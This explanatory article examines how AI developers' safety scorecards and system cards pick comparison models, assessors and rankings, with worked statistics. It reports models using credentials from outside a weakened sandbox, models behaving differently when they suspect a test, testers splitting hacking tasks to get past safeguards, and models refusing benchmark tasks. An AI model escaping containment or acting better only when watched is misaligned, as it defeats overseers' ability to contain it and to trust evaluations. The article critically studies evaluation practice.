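# Self-chosen comparisons, paid auditors and cited rankings in AI safety scorecards

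## What is an AI safety scorecard, and what does its publisher get to choose?

An AI safety scorecard is a published table, report or web page that scores, grades or ranks an organisation or its products on safety. Companies that build AI models publish many of these scorecards about themselves. The company usually decides which tests to run, which other models to show beside its own, which auditors to bring in and which outside results to quote. Customers, investors, officials and people a faulty model could harm see only the outcome of those decisions.

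The main form of AI safety scorecard is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card or model report, and a current one can run to more than 200 pages. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, and observe that companies cite the results of these tests to support important claims about risk. But many reports leave out how the company ran the tests or how the results influenced its judgement.

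Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several models and is structured as an argument with numbered claims. One claim is that expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) is low. "Low" is a grade on a verbal scale that Anthropic applies to itself.

Developers also post results online. OpenAI collects its system cards and their updates on a page called *Deployment safety*. It has also run a Safety Evaluations Hub, which it launched in response to claims that it did not take safety seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The hub lets the company add to the results that system cards give at launch. Publishers can change online documents after readers have seen them. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)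 on three dates in the month of its release, correcting some health scores and removing a comparison chart "to reduce confusion", and kept a public log of the edits.

An outside body can also draw up a scorecard, typically an index that grades or ranks several companies by one method. An outsider can use STREAM as the rubric, marking each company's report on whether it gives details such as the number of test questions and the exact model version. A high mark means the reporting is clear, but as McCaslin and colleagues state, it does not measure whether the tests were good.

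### One safety table, item by item

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, includes a table of models' "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts where the model's response did not facilitate the harm. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable is the general release and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. The API column covers the model as used by other companies' software, with no added instructions. On the consumer website, Claude.ai, Anthropic adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions the model receives before the user's words. The rows below run from the highest API rate to the lowest, whereas Anthropic lists the new model first.

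| Model | API, no system prompt | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20) | not offered there |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) |
| Fable 5.1 (new) | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |

Anthropic chose the test. The prompts cover 16 policy areas and seven languages, and each is a request that is harmful or clearly breaks Anthropic's Usage Policy, its rules for customers. The company's own rules therefore largely determine what counts as a failure.

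All four comparison models are earlier Claude models, so the table doesn't show whether Claude is safer than competitors' products. Fable 5.1 ranks last of five models on the API. On Claude.ai it ranks second of four, and its gap to Fable 5 is far smaller than the margin of error. Anthropic describes the API result as a drop of almost two percentage points from Opus 5. The drop from Fable 5, the model that Fable 5.1 succeeds, is 2.27 points. Opus 5 was the most recent release, which is an ordinary reason to use it, but it also gives the smallest gap of the four. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again used Opus 5 for comparison and again reported a slightly lower rate. Older cards are hard to use for tracking the longer trend because Anthropic warns that routine updates to the test have changed the earlier models' scores.

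The publisher also chooses the settings for the test. Anthropic switched off the extra safeguards it applies in real use, such as live monitoring of conversations, and reported results both with and without the system prompt. On the API, without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of prompts and Opus 5 on 3.66%. On Claude.ai, with the system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed about a third as often as Opus 5. If Anthropic had published only one of these comparisons, it could have accurately reported that the new model was safer than Opus 5 or that it was less safe, depending on which one it chose.

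The publisher also chooses the assessor. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations in-house and says it graded this one itself, in a way it calls deliberately conservative. Many of the responses it marked as failures actively discouraged drug use but still contained procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have given the same transcripts a higher score.

The publisher chooses how to word a result. "Harmless response rates" of 94.67% and 96.34% look close, but the same results look further apart as failure rates of 5.33% and 3.66%. In the summary at the front of the card, Anthropic writes that the model gave undesirable responses "somewhat more often than recent Claude models", which is fair, but the size of the change doesn't appear until page 60.

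These decisions don't make the table dishonest. Anthropic published a result in which its new model came last, and explained why. But one organisation made all five decisions, and a less candid publisher could have made them differently without printing any false numbers.

The choice of test can also favor one model. For its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI compared Astra with two of its predecessors on a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Attacking models wrote these prompts under instructions to defeat past GPT models. The older models refused less often, as OpenAI said was to be expected. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all prompts, but on entirely different ones. A test built from the older model's failures would give the older model 0% and the newer one 100%, although the two are equally safe. OpenAI took half its prompts from an attacker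 that it had kept out of Astra's training. This guards against a separate problem, that Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks. Astra also improved on the earlier models in OpenAI's multi-turn test, which is better evidence because the attackers adjust to each model's answers.

### The comparison, the assessor and the quoted ranking

A comparison set is the group of models, companies or earlier versions against which a publisher shows a result. In a November 2026 test, Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model contained. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The improvement looks large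 only if the comparison set includes Mythos 5. McCaslin and colleagues note that some companies have compared their models' general capabilities with outdated scores from competitors, and they warn that the same could happen in safety reporting.

Second, the publisher chooses the assessor. Anthropic contracted outside testers, including a firm called Trajectory Labs, to test Fable 5.1's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The firm spent roughly 74 hours testing, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was permitted security work, and that in the other ten the testers had split the task into smaller requests that its policy also allows. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic may well be right, but this is the developer's own interpretation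 of the outside firm's findings.

This complicates the usual division between first-party results, which the model's developer reports, and third-party results, which someone else reports. Trajectory Labs did third-party work, but it reaches readers of the system card as a first-party report. Competitors' scores are similarly hard to classify. Anthropic generally takes them from the competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards, but sometimes runs the tests itself, so neighbouring figures in a table may come from different organisations.

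Finally, the publisher chooses whether to cite an outside body's ranking of companies or models, and which of its results to repeat. Companies already make this choice when they advertise capabilities. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it chose to advertise a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long work assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the outside body behind the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model stepped in.

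### Who checks, and for whom

Assurance is a conclusion, meant for outside readers, by someone other than the reporting organisation on whether its claims hold. It involves three parties: the one who makes the claim, the one who checks it and the reader who relies on it. Accountants call assurance limited or reasonable, depending on how much checking supports the conclusion. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, writes in its *Independent Evaluations* chapter (2024) that an auditor should ask whether a system's processes, controls and performance are "as claimed".

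Outside testing does not always answer that question, because the tester may measure something close to the claim instead of the claim itself. Anthropic stated in its card for Mythos 5.2 that internal use of the model did not double the pace of its AI research, which would have met a threshold in its safety policy. At about the same time METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by as much as three. The blogger thezvi compared the two statements in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and argued that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a factor of two. METR's estimate concerned a later internal model, so it does not settle the point. METR had also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research, but full automation is a much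 higher bar. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met the lower threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Sometimes readers can't do that work at all, because the full details of a test can't safely be published. Details of a biological weapons test, for example, might help someone build a weapon. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave the details out of its public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement, which readers must then rely on entirely.

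Readers bear the risk of a wrong claim but normally hire nobody to check it. They are numerous and scattered, and each has too little at stake to pay for weeks of expert testing. Anyone who did pay would be funding a result that the others could use for free. An assessor who wants to examine a model before release also needs the developer's permission. The developer has the model, the budget and a reason to want a published conclusion, so it tends to become the client. In self-commissioned assurance, the organisation being checked chooses the provider and often pays it. A public body can act on readers' behalf instead, as the UK AI Security Institute does when it tests models before release.

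### Independence, competence and access

An assessor is independent if it has no ties of money, control, career or access that could influence which questions it asks, what it finds or what it publishes. Independence is easy to confuse with competence, or with having enough information to do the job.

A developer's own staff usually have the best access but no independence. NTIA accepted in 2024 that self-assessment benefits from access to the relevant material, and that internal methods were then more mature than external ones. It still judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, because organisations may go easier on themselves than outsiders would. A software trade group had told NTIA that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to disclose their internal assessments, and NTIA agreed that outside pressure could work against rigorous self-examination.

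Testers who work only with a released product are free to publish what they find, but they cannot test the underlying model without its safeguards. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected outside tests of Claude Fable 5. The model's safeguards blocked many questions or passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On Agents' Last Exam, the evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks. One testing firm, Artificial Analysis, counted the older model's answers in the score. Another, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. The scores therefore partly reflect how each firm chose to count refusals and the older model's answers.

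Early access does not remove this difficulty. The version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, and thezvi inferred from METR's account that METR could run fairly few tests. Evaluators also need expertise. Even someone with no ties to a developer and full access to its files needs to know chemistry to judge whether an answer would help a poisoner. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want reports to describe the people who graded the answers and how much they agreed with one another.

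### Why sustainability reports are a useful comparison

McCaslin and colleagues draw warnings from other industries, including Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the tobacco industry's selective funding of research. Those cases involved deception, whereas the everyday problem is closer to that of sustainability reports, in which companies publish figures on their environmental and social effects. Much of what these reports show can depend on choices that break no rule. A company may pick the base year for measuring its emissions cuts, hire the firm that checks its figures and quote the rating that suits it. Companies have made these choices for decades, long enough for researchers to study the results and for regulators to respond. The match is imperfect because each tester decides what counts as a "harmless response", while a tonne of carbon dioxide has an agreed definition.

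## How much can the choice of comparison set change a result?

A different choice of rivals can move a model from last place to first without any change in its own score. In an invented example, a model complies with 4% of the harmful requests in a test. Ten rivals take the same test under the same conditions and comply with 1, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 20%. Lower is better, and the publisher can print the scores of all ten rivals or only four.

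| Rivals in the table | The model's rank | Its 4% against the rivals' mean |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 6th of 11 | 37% below (mean 6.3%) |
| 5, 8, 12 and 20% | 1st of 5 | 64% below (mean 11.25%) |
| 1, 2, 2.5 and 3% | 5th of 5 | 88% above (mean 2.125%) |

A publisher that prints all ten still has to choose an average. The model is only 6% below the rivals' median of 4.25%, but 37% below their mean, which is higher largely because of one rival at 20%. Without that rival, the mean drops to about 4.8% and the model's lead over it shrinks to 16%.

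The choice of tests can reverse the order of two models, but the choice of rivals can't. The rival at 3% beats the model in every table that includes both. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how easily the choice of tests can change a ranking. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets, then looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best. With four datasets, which they say is what most studies report, they could present 46% of the methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives a more extreme example, a method that throws away the first quarter of every series. It does badly across the whole archive, but it beat the baseline on all twenty datasets its inventors chose to report.

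### Would a neutral choice have given the same picture?

An outsider usually can't tell whether a publisher picked its comparisons before or after seeing the results. A reader can, however, work out how often a random choice would have put the model first. Suppose there are n rivals in all, w of them score worse than the model, and the publisher shows k. The share of possible sets that put the model first is

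C(w,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In the example, five of the ten rivals are worse, and the publisher shows four. There are C(10,4) = 210 possible sets, and C(5,4) = 5 of them contain only worse rivals. The share is 5/210, or 2.4%. The model would come second in 24% of the sets, third in 48%, fourth in 24% and last in 2.4%. A neutral choice would therefore most often have put it in the middle, where it belongs.

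The result depends heavily on how many rivals are in the set. With two rivals, the model comes first in 22% of possible sets, so first place in such a small table is weak evidence of quality. With six, it never comes first, because at least one of them must be better. The model's true position matters too. If eight of the ten rivals were worse, rather than five, a random set of four would put the model first a third of the time, and a reader would have no reason to be suspicious.

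To use the formula, a reader needs scores for the whole field from one test, which usually means finding an outside source that tested every model. The reader also has to decide which models belong in the field. Adding ten obscure, unsafe models would raise w and make almost any first place look ordinary.

The formula also treats the scores as exact. On a test of 1,000 requests, the gap between 3.5% and 4% could easily be due to chance, so the rival at 3.5% may really be worse than the model. If so, w is six and the share triples to 7.1%.

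The biggest assumption is that a neutral publisher would be equally likely to pick any set. Real publishers tend to pick the best-known competitors, and those may be mostly safe or mostly unsafe. A share of 2.4% is a reason to ask how the publisher chose, but it doesn't mean there is a 97.6% probability that the publisher cheated. Someone who checked 50 honest scorecards of this kind with randomly drawn rivals would expect to find about one such result by luck.

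### Changing the rivals' scores

So far the example has assumed that all the models took the same test under the same conditions. The guide *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) points out that people who want to show that their model is superior typically choose the competitors, re-score them and choose the benchmarks. A publisher can keep the same rivals and still change the result by changing how it obtains their scores.

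Whether a model is tested with its safeguards makes one of the largest differences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, includes an in-house safety test of 1,120 questions. R1 alone gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them, worse than all four outside models in the table. With DeepSeek's filter added, the rate fell to 8.5%, better than all four. The filter checks each question against a list of keywords and sends matching conversations to another model for review. It also raised the share of questions that R1 rejected from 5.6% to 27.3%.

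Either row could be the right comparison, depending on how R1 is used. The outside models' scores included whatever filters their makers apply, so the filtered row compares one finished service with another. But R1 is also free to download, and the unfiltered row fits developers who run it themselves, because they don't get the filter unless they build one. DeepSeek published both rows and advised those developers to add a similar system. The same problem arises in tests of dangerous capabilities, such as a hacking benchmark that Anthropic ran on Mythos 5 with all safeguards off. Anthropic warned that the results might not be comparable with leaderboard entries made under normal use.

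A publisher can also compare its new model with an old version of a rival. Suppose the rival at 5% in the invented example has since released an update that scores 2%. The publisher's model then has a failure rate 20% lower than the old version's but twice as high as the new one's. DeepSeek's table includes the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, although DeepSeek evidently had access to the November 2024 version, which it used to grade the answers. The May version had the highest unsafe rate of the four outside models, at 22%. Filtered R1's unsafe rate is 39% below the outside models' mean if the May version is included and 24% below if it is left out. Readers can't tell from the table whether the November version would have done any better.

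Copying scores from other reports saves the cost of testing, but failures may have been counted differently in each report. Reports often differ in the number of tries they allow per request. If a model has a 4% chance of complying each time someone sends a harmful request, the chance that it complies at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%. A table that set one developer's single-try figure beside another's ten-try figure would therefore show failure rates more than eight times apart for two identical models. The gap would be smaller if the failures were concentrated on a few requests. A model that always fails on the same 4% of requests and never on the rest would score 4% either way.

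Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, retested Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. An earlier study had reported that the model complied with 31% of a set of 160 prompts, with one try per prompt. When Chouldechova and colleagues allowed 50 tries per prompt and set the model to answer more randomly, the figure was 83%, without any clever attack. They didn't have the earlier study's exact grader, but they expected the two graders to agree on most answers.

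Graders cause trouble even when every model gets the same one. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each really give in to half of all attacks, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. The expected measured rate is

(share of real failures caught × true failure rate) + (share of safe answers wrongly flagged × true safe rate)

Suppose two systems each fail half the time. If the grader catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers, that system appears to fail 46% of the time. If it catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its safe answers, that system appears to fail 60% of the time. One research group found a similar problem in practice. Its graders often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

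Scores can differ even more when reports use different graders. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), three grading methods gave average attack success rates of 68%, 20% and 27% for the same eight attacks on the same three models. The least safe model was the same under all three methods, however.

A publisher can avoid the mismatch by testing the rivals itself. But it then decides how carefully to run them, and it has little reason to help a competitor perform at its best. Stoltz and colleagues cite a review of 76 papers whose authors said that machine learning solved a class of equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of the papers, the authors had understated how well the standard methods performed.

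### Comparing a model with its own relatives

A developer that compares a new model only with its own earlier ones avoids most of these problems, since it can run every model the same way, but it still has to choose which earlier model to emphasise. For the sandbox test described earlier, Help Net Security lists four earlier Claude models beside Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2's rate of 3.1% is 6% lower than that of Opus 5.5 (3.3%), 39% lower than Sonnet 5.5 (5.1%), 85% lower than Mythos 5.1 (21%) and 92% lower than Mythos 5 (39%). Mythos 5.1 is the direct predecessor, so 85% is probably the fairest single figure for an upgrade, though a customer already using Opus 5.5 would care more about the 6%.

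Even a large improvement can leave a model near the bottom of the market. Suppose the rival with a 12% failure rate in the invented example had a rate of 24% a year earlier. Its developer could truthfully announce that it had halved the model's failure rate, and the model would still be the second worst.

Small changes for the worse can also add up. If five releases in a row each raise the failure rate by half a percentage point, on a test with a margin of error of 0.7 points, the developer could reasonably report no clear change from the last model each time, while the rate rises from 4% to 6.5%. In the invented example, that moves the model from sixth place to eighth. The blogger thezvi raised a similar worry about Anthropic's risk argument for Mythos 5.2, which is framed as changes since the previous assessment. thezvi liked the format and thought it more or less unavoidable when releases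 are so frequent, but feared that Anthropic would dismiss each small change and keep relying on an old argument for too long.

The margins of error can be much wider than in that example. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model responded appropriately in 69% of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, give or take 9 points. Opus 4.8 scored 61%, give or take 10 points. Anthropic called the two models comparable, which is the better reading with margins this wide, but a publisher could have advertised an eight-point improvement.

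Finally, a developer can test several variants of its own model and publish only the best score. Suppose it makes ten identical copies of the 4% model and tests each on a separate random sample of 1,000 requests. Their scores will vary by chance around 4%, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of about 0.62 points. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, so the developer can expect its best copy to score about 3.05%. That is low enough to overtake the rival at 3.5%, though the model hasn't improved. The gain grows slowly with more variants, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to about 2.5 for a hundred.

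In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report luck of this kind in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. They entered two identical copies of a model, and four other models ranked between them.

Developers normally try several variants before a release, and some are safer than others, so part of the apparent gain from choosing the best-scoring variant is real. If real differences and luck contribute equally to the variance in the scores, about half of that gain is real. The developer can estimate the real part by testing the chosen variant again on new requests, because the lucky part won't, on average, recur.

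### Good reasons for a narrow comparison

A developer deciding whether to replace one model with another mainly needs to know whether the new one is safer, so the previous version is the right comparison and often the only one necessary. Even a comparison set this narrow can produce unflattering results. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the new model handled conversations about tracking and surveillance, and about influence operations, worse than Opus 5 did.

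Sometimes a developer can't access a rival's model. DeepSeek used OpenAI's official figures for o1's capabilities because, it explained, o1 was hard to access from mainland China. Similarly, a competitor that hasn't passed one of the verification programmes described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) can't test Mythos. It could test only Fable, and some of Fable's answers would come from an older model.

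Testing also costs money, and a small comparison can be accurate if someone chooses it by a sensible rule. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, looked for small groups of datasets that would preserve the ranking from a full benchmark. For time series classification, their best rule needed only five datasets to produce a ranking that correlated 0.95 with the full one (1 is perfect agreement). For recommender systems, their rules did little better than choosing at random.

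Size and price can also justify a short list. A hospital that can afford only a small, cheap model gains nothing from seeing how the most expensive ones behave. If the rivals at 5, 8, 12 and 20% are the only others in its price range, the hospital needs to know that the model came first among them, even though randomly chosen rivals would have put it first only 2.4% of the time. For readers to know that price was the reason for the short list, the publisher would have to state the price range and include every model in it.

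## What do AI developers compare themselves with in practice?

AI developers often compare a new model's abilities with those of competing products. On safety, recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI compare the new model mostly with the company's own earlier models. Two 2026 studies counted the sources of published comparison scores. Both cover model reporting in general, much of which concerns capabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about safety scorecards.

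### Where rivals' scores come from

*The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In eight of the reports, the developer reran the competing models under one setup, which removes many of the mismatches in settings and graders that can distort a table. In 22, the developer copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports. At least ten did neither. Only eight of the 40 reports included any evaluation by a third party.

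Because tests differ, readers need to know which scores a developer copied from other sources. In its report on Mistral 7B, the French developer Mistral ran every comparison model through its own test software, so readers knew where each number came from.

Language models did the coding for this study. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol each read every report and backed each answer with a quotation and a page number. A script checked that the quotations existed, and a third model, xAI's Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. No human had checked the coding when Türkoğlu published it. The two coders agreed fairly well on these items, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.73 and 0.88. When the script couldn't find a quotation, the answer fell to the lowest level, so such mistakes would make reports look worse than they were.

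The sample also has gaps. Türkoğlu drew the 40 reports at random from 64 eligible ones linked in the documentation of a popular library of model code. The study leaves out 80 of the library's 171 model designs because their documentation links to no paper on arXiv, the preprint server that supplied all the reports. Türkoğlu describes these 80 as the least documented. The study also leaves out closed models such as Claude, and only 12 of the 40 reports date from 2025 or 2026.

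Copied scores would do little harm if every tester got the same result for the same model. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how often that happens, using about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other score to check it against. That party was often an outside tester rather than the developer.

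In 181 cases, more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (52%). Reuel and colleagues give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all the pairs that several parties had reported, so the 52% seems to apply only where a direct comparison was possible.

Reuel and colleagues don't state which organisation reported the higher score, so these gaps don't show that developers exaggerate. Their fixed 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance. Suppose two honest testers each give a model 200 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Their scores will differ by more than five percentage points about 30% of the time. Differences in test settings probably explain some of the other gaps, but readers can rarely check. In 180 pairs with results from both sides, developers reported none of the basic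 settings needed to repeat the test, and third parties reported 17% of them on average.

Safety benchmarks did better on outside reporting. Developers were the only source of results for just 0.8% of them, compared with 15.1% of agentic benchmarks (tests in which a model carries out tasks with tools) and 12.5% of general ones. But outsiders can report scores only on tests they can run, and many of the main results in system cards, such as Anthropic's harmless response rate, come from in-house tests. The 0.8% figure is therefore much less reassuring about the tables developers publish than about public safety benchmarks.

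### Do developers publish only their best scores?

A developer that has several scores for its own model can choose which one to publish, even if they differ only by chance. In March 2025, Singh and colleagues tested two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, on Chatbot Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are the usual 95% ranges, chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

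They also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both were serious candidates for release, with slightly different strengths. The two versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. A 38-point gap is harder to put down to luck, so the Arena's users probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. A developer could test both versions this way and publish only the higher score.

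Chatbot Arena allowed some developers to test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. In the first three months of 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased models from Meta on the site, shortly before the company launched Llama 4, and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. They couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't measure what Meta gained. The margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 22 points above its true level on average. Real differences between the variants would add to that.

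The simulation in "The Leaderboard Illusion" is less helpful, because the paper summarizes it in two incompatible ways. In one place, ten variants raise the best score by about 100 points, and in another, 20 variants raise it by about 50. Many of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its model to users too rarely. They disclosed this, and it doesn't affect the result with identical copies. But Chatbot Arena measures which answers users prefer, so a high score there is little evidence of safety.

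The best evidence that developers don't do this on a large scale comes from a study of ordinary benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from many tests into one capability figure for each model. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

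They then split benchmarks created since 2024 into nine on which at least one of eight major developers had publicly reported a score and ten on which none had. If developers train their models for the tests they advertise, or publish only the flattering results, their models should look more capable on the nine reported benchmarks.

They did, but only by 0.12 units on average, or between two and three months of progress at the recent pace of 0.55 units a year. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Ho and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the benchmarks into random groups and measured the gap again, repeating the test with different benchmarks as the fixed reference point for the scale. The p-values, which give the probability of a gap at least this large under random grouping, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. These are all above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so Ho and colleagues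 found no significant sign that developers had optimised for benchmarks or reported them strategically.

With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the gap would have been statistically significant only if it had reached 0.2 to 0.25 units, or about four to six months of progress. The grouping was also crude, because a benchmark went into the first group even if only one developer had reported it once. Averaging over many models could hide one developer that games its scores. Training aimed at a famous coding test may also improve results on obscure ones, which would shrink the gap.

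The test could not detect some kinds of selection. Part of the data came from tests that the research group Epoch AI ran itself under consistent conditions, so those data would not show whether a developer had used a flattering setup in its own report. Ho and colleagues also did not look at which rivals developers put in their tables. Their benchmarks measure capabilities, and the incentives for safety scores may differ. Google DeepMind funded the work and employs two of the five authors, so one of the developers being examined had a stake in the result.

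Even with these limits, the result is good evidence that capability scores on well-known benchmarks are not mostly a product of gaming. It doesn't conflict with what Singh and colleagues found about Chatbot Arena, because the Arena had unusually generous rules and Ho and colleagues didn't include it.

### What recent system cards compare

The table below lists one main safety comparison for each of five models. The DeepSeek report is older than the others but is included because it does name rivals.

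| Model | Safety result | Compared with | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Use of credentials or files outside a weakened sandbox | Own models: Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Responses to difficult requests from real use and from human attackers | Own model: GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Harmful requests, user wellbeing, bias | Own model: Opus 5 | Anthropic |
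| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Harmless response rate | Own models: Mythos 5, Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Unsafe answers to 1,120 questions | Four outside models, including the May 2024 version of GPT-4o | DeepSeek |

Five results from three developers are too few to establish an industry-wide habit, and a long system card may include rivals in some of its other tests. But the contrast with capabilities is clear in Anthropic's latest release. The company named competitors when it advertised the coding skills of Fable 5.2, reporting a score of 49.1% on the FrontierCode 2.0 test, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%, according to the-geek.ru's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*.

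The sandbox results described earlier compare Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) with other Claude models, including Opus 5.5 (3.3%) and Mythos 5 (39%). Help Net Security reports that Anthropic used more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. If every model faced all of them, Mythos 5.2 differs from Opus 5.5 by about four scenarios, which is well within chance, and from Mythos 5 by about 650. Mythos 5.2 therefore did far better than Mythos 5 on this test, but not measurably better than Opus 5.5. The results don't show how a GPT or Gemini model would do.

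The newest Claude models are also difficult to compare with older ones. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, part of an improvement over its predecessor could come from that suspicion.

Anthropic would struggle to run a fair sandbox test on a competitor's model, because it can remove the safeguards around its own models but not the ones that OpenAI or Google apply on their servers. The competitor might also object to a test that prompts its model to break out of the sandbox. Capability tests cause fewer of these problems, and several outside organisations publish capability scores that a developer can quote.

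A comparison with competitors can also be too vague to use. In its launch material for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic cited a security firm's finding that one in six of the confirmed software bugs Mythos discovered had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. Anthropic didn't name the firm or list the other models, so readers can't judge how strong the competition was.

The comparison model sometimes changes within a single card. In the summary of its Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic compares the model's skills in biology and AI research with those of Mythos 5.1, but its handling of harmful requests with that of Opus 5. This is sensible because Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable model, which makes it the best guide to whether Opus 5.5 has reached a dangerous new level of skill, and Opus 5 was the model most customers would be replacing. However, the summary doesn't show whether Opus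 5.5 handles harmful requests better than Mythos 5.1.

For one test, Anthropic gives only a ranking. Of the models tested as agents, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks most often, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic reports both results in the same sentence, and leaving out the second would have made a mixed result look good.

OpenAI also summarises the safety of GPT-6 Astra by comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that Astra is safer with harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. Reporting both results is good practice, since a model could improve on either one by getting worse on the other. Such a comparison is fair only if the tests don't resemble the new model's training more closely than the old model's. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training. It also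 wrote that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

A comparison with an older model shows whether a risk is rising or falling, but not when it becomes too high. Anthropic gave teams of experts a biology task and had graders estimate how long the work would have taken without the model. The estimate was 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, almost 80% more than the 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 still fell short of its next biology threshold. In a review of the card, thezvi agreed, seeing only a small chance that such an incremental improvement had crossed the threshold, but wanted to know what number would have led to a different decision.

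### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

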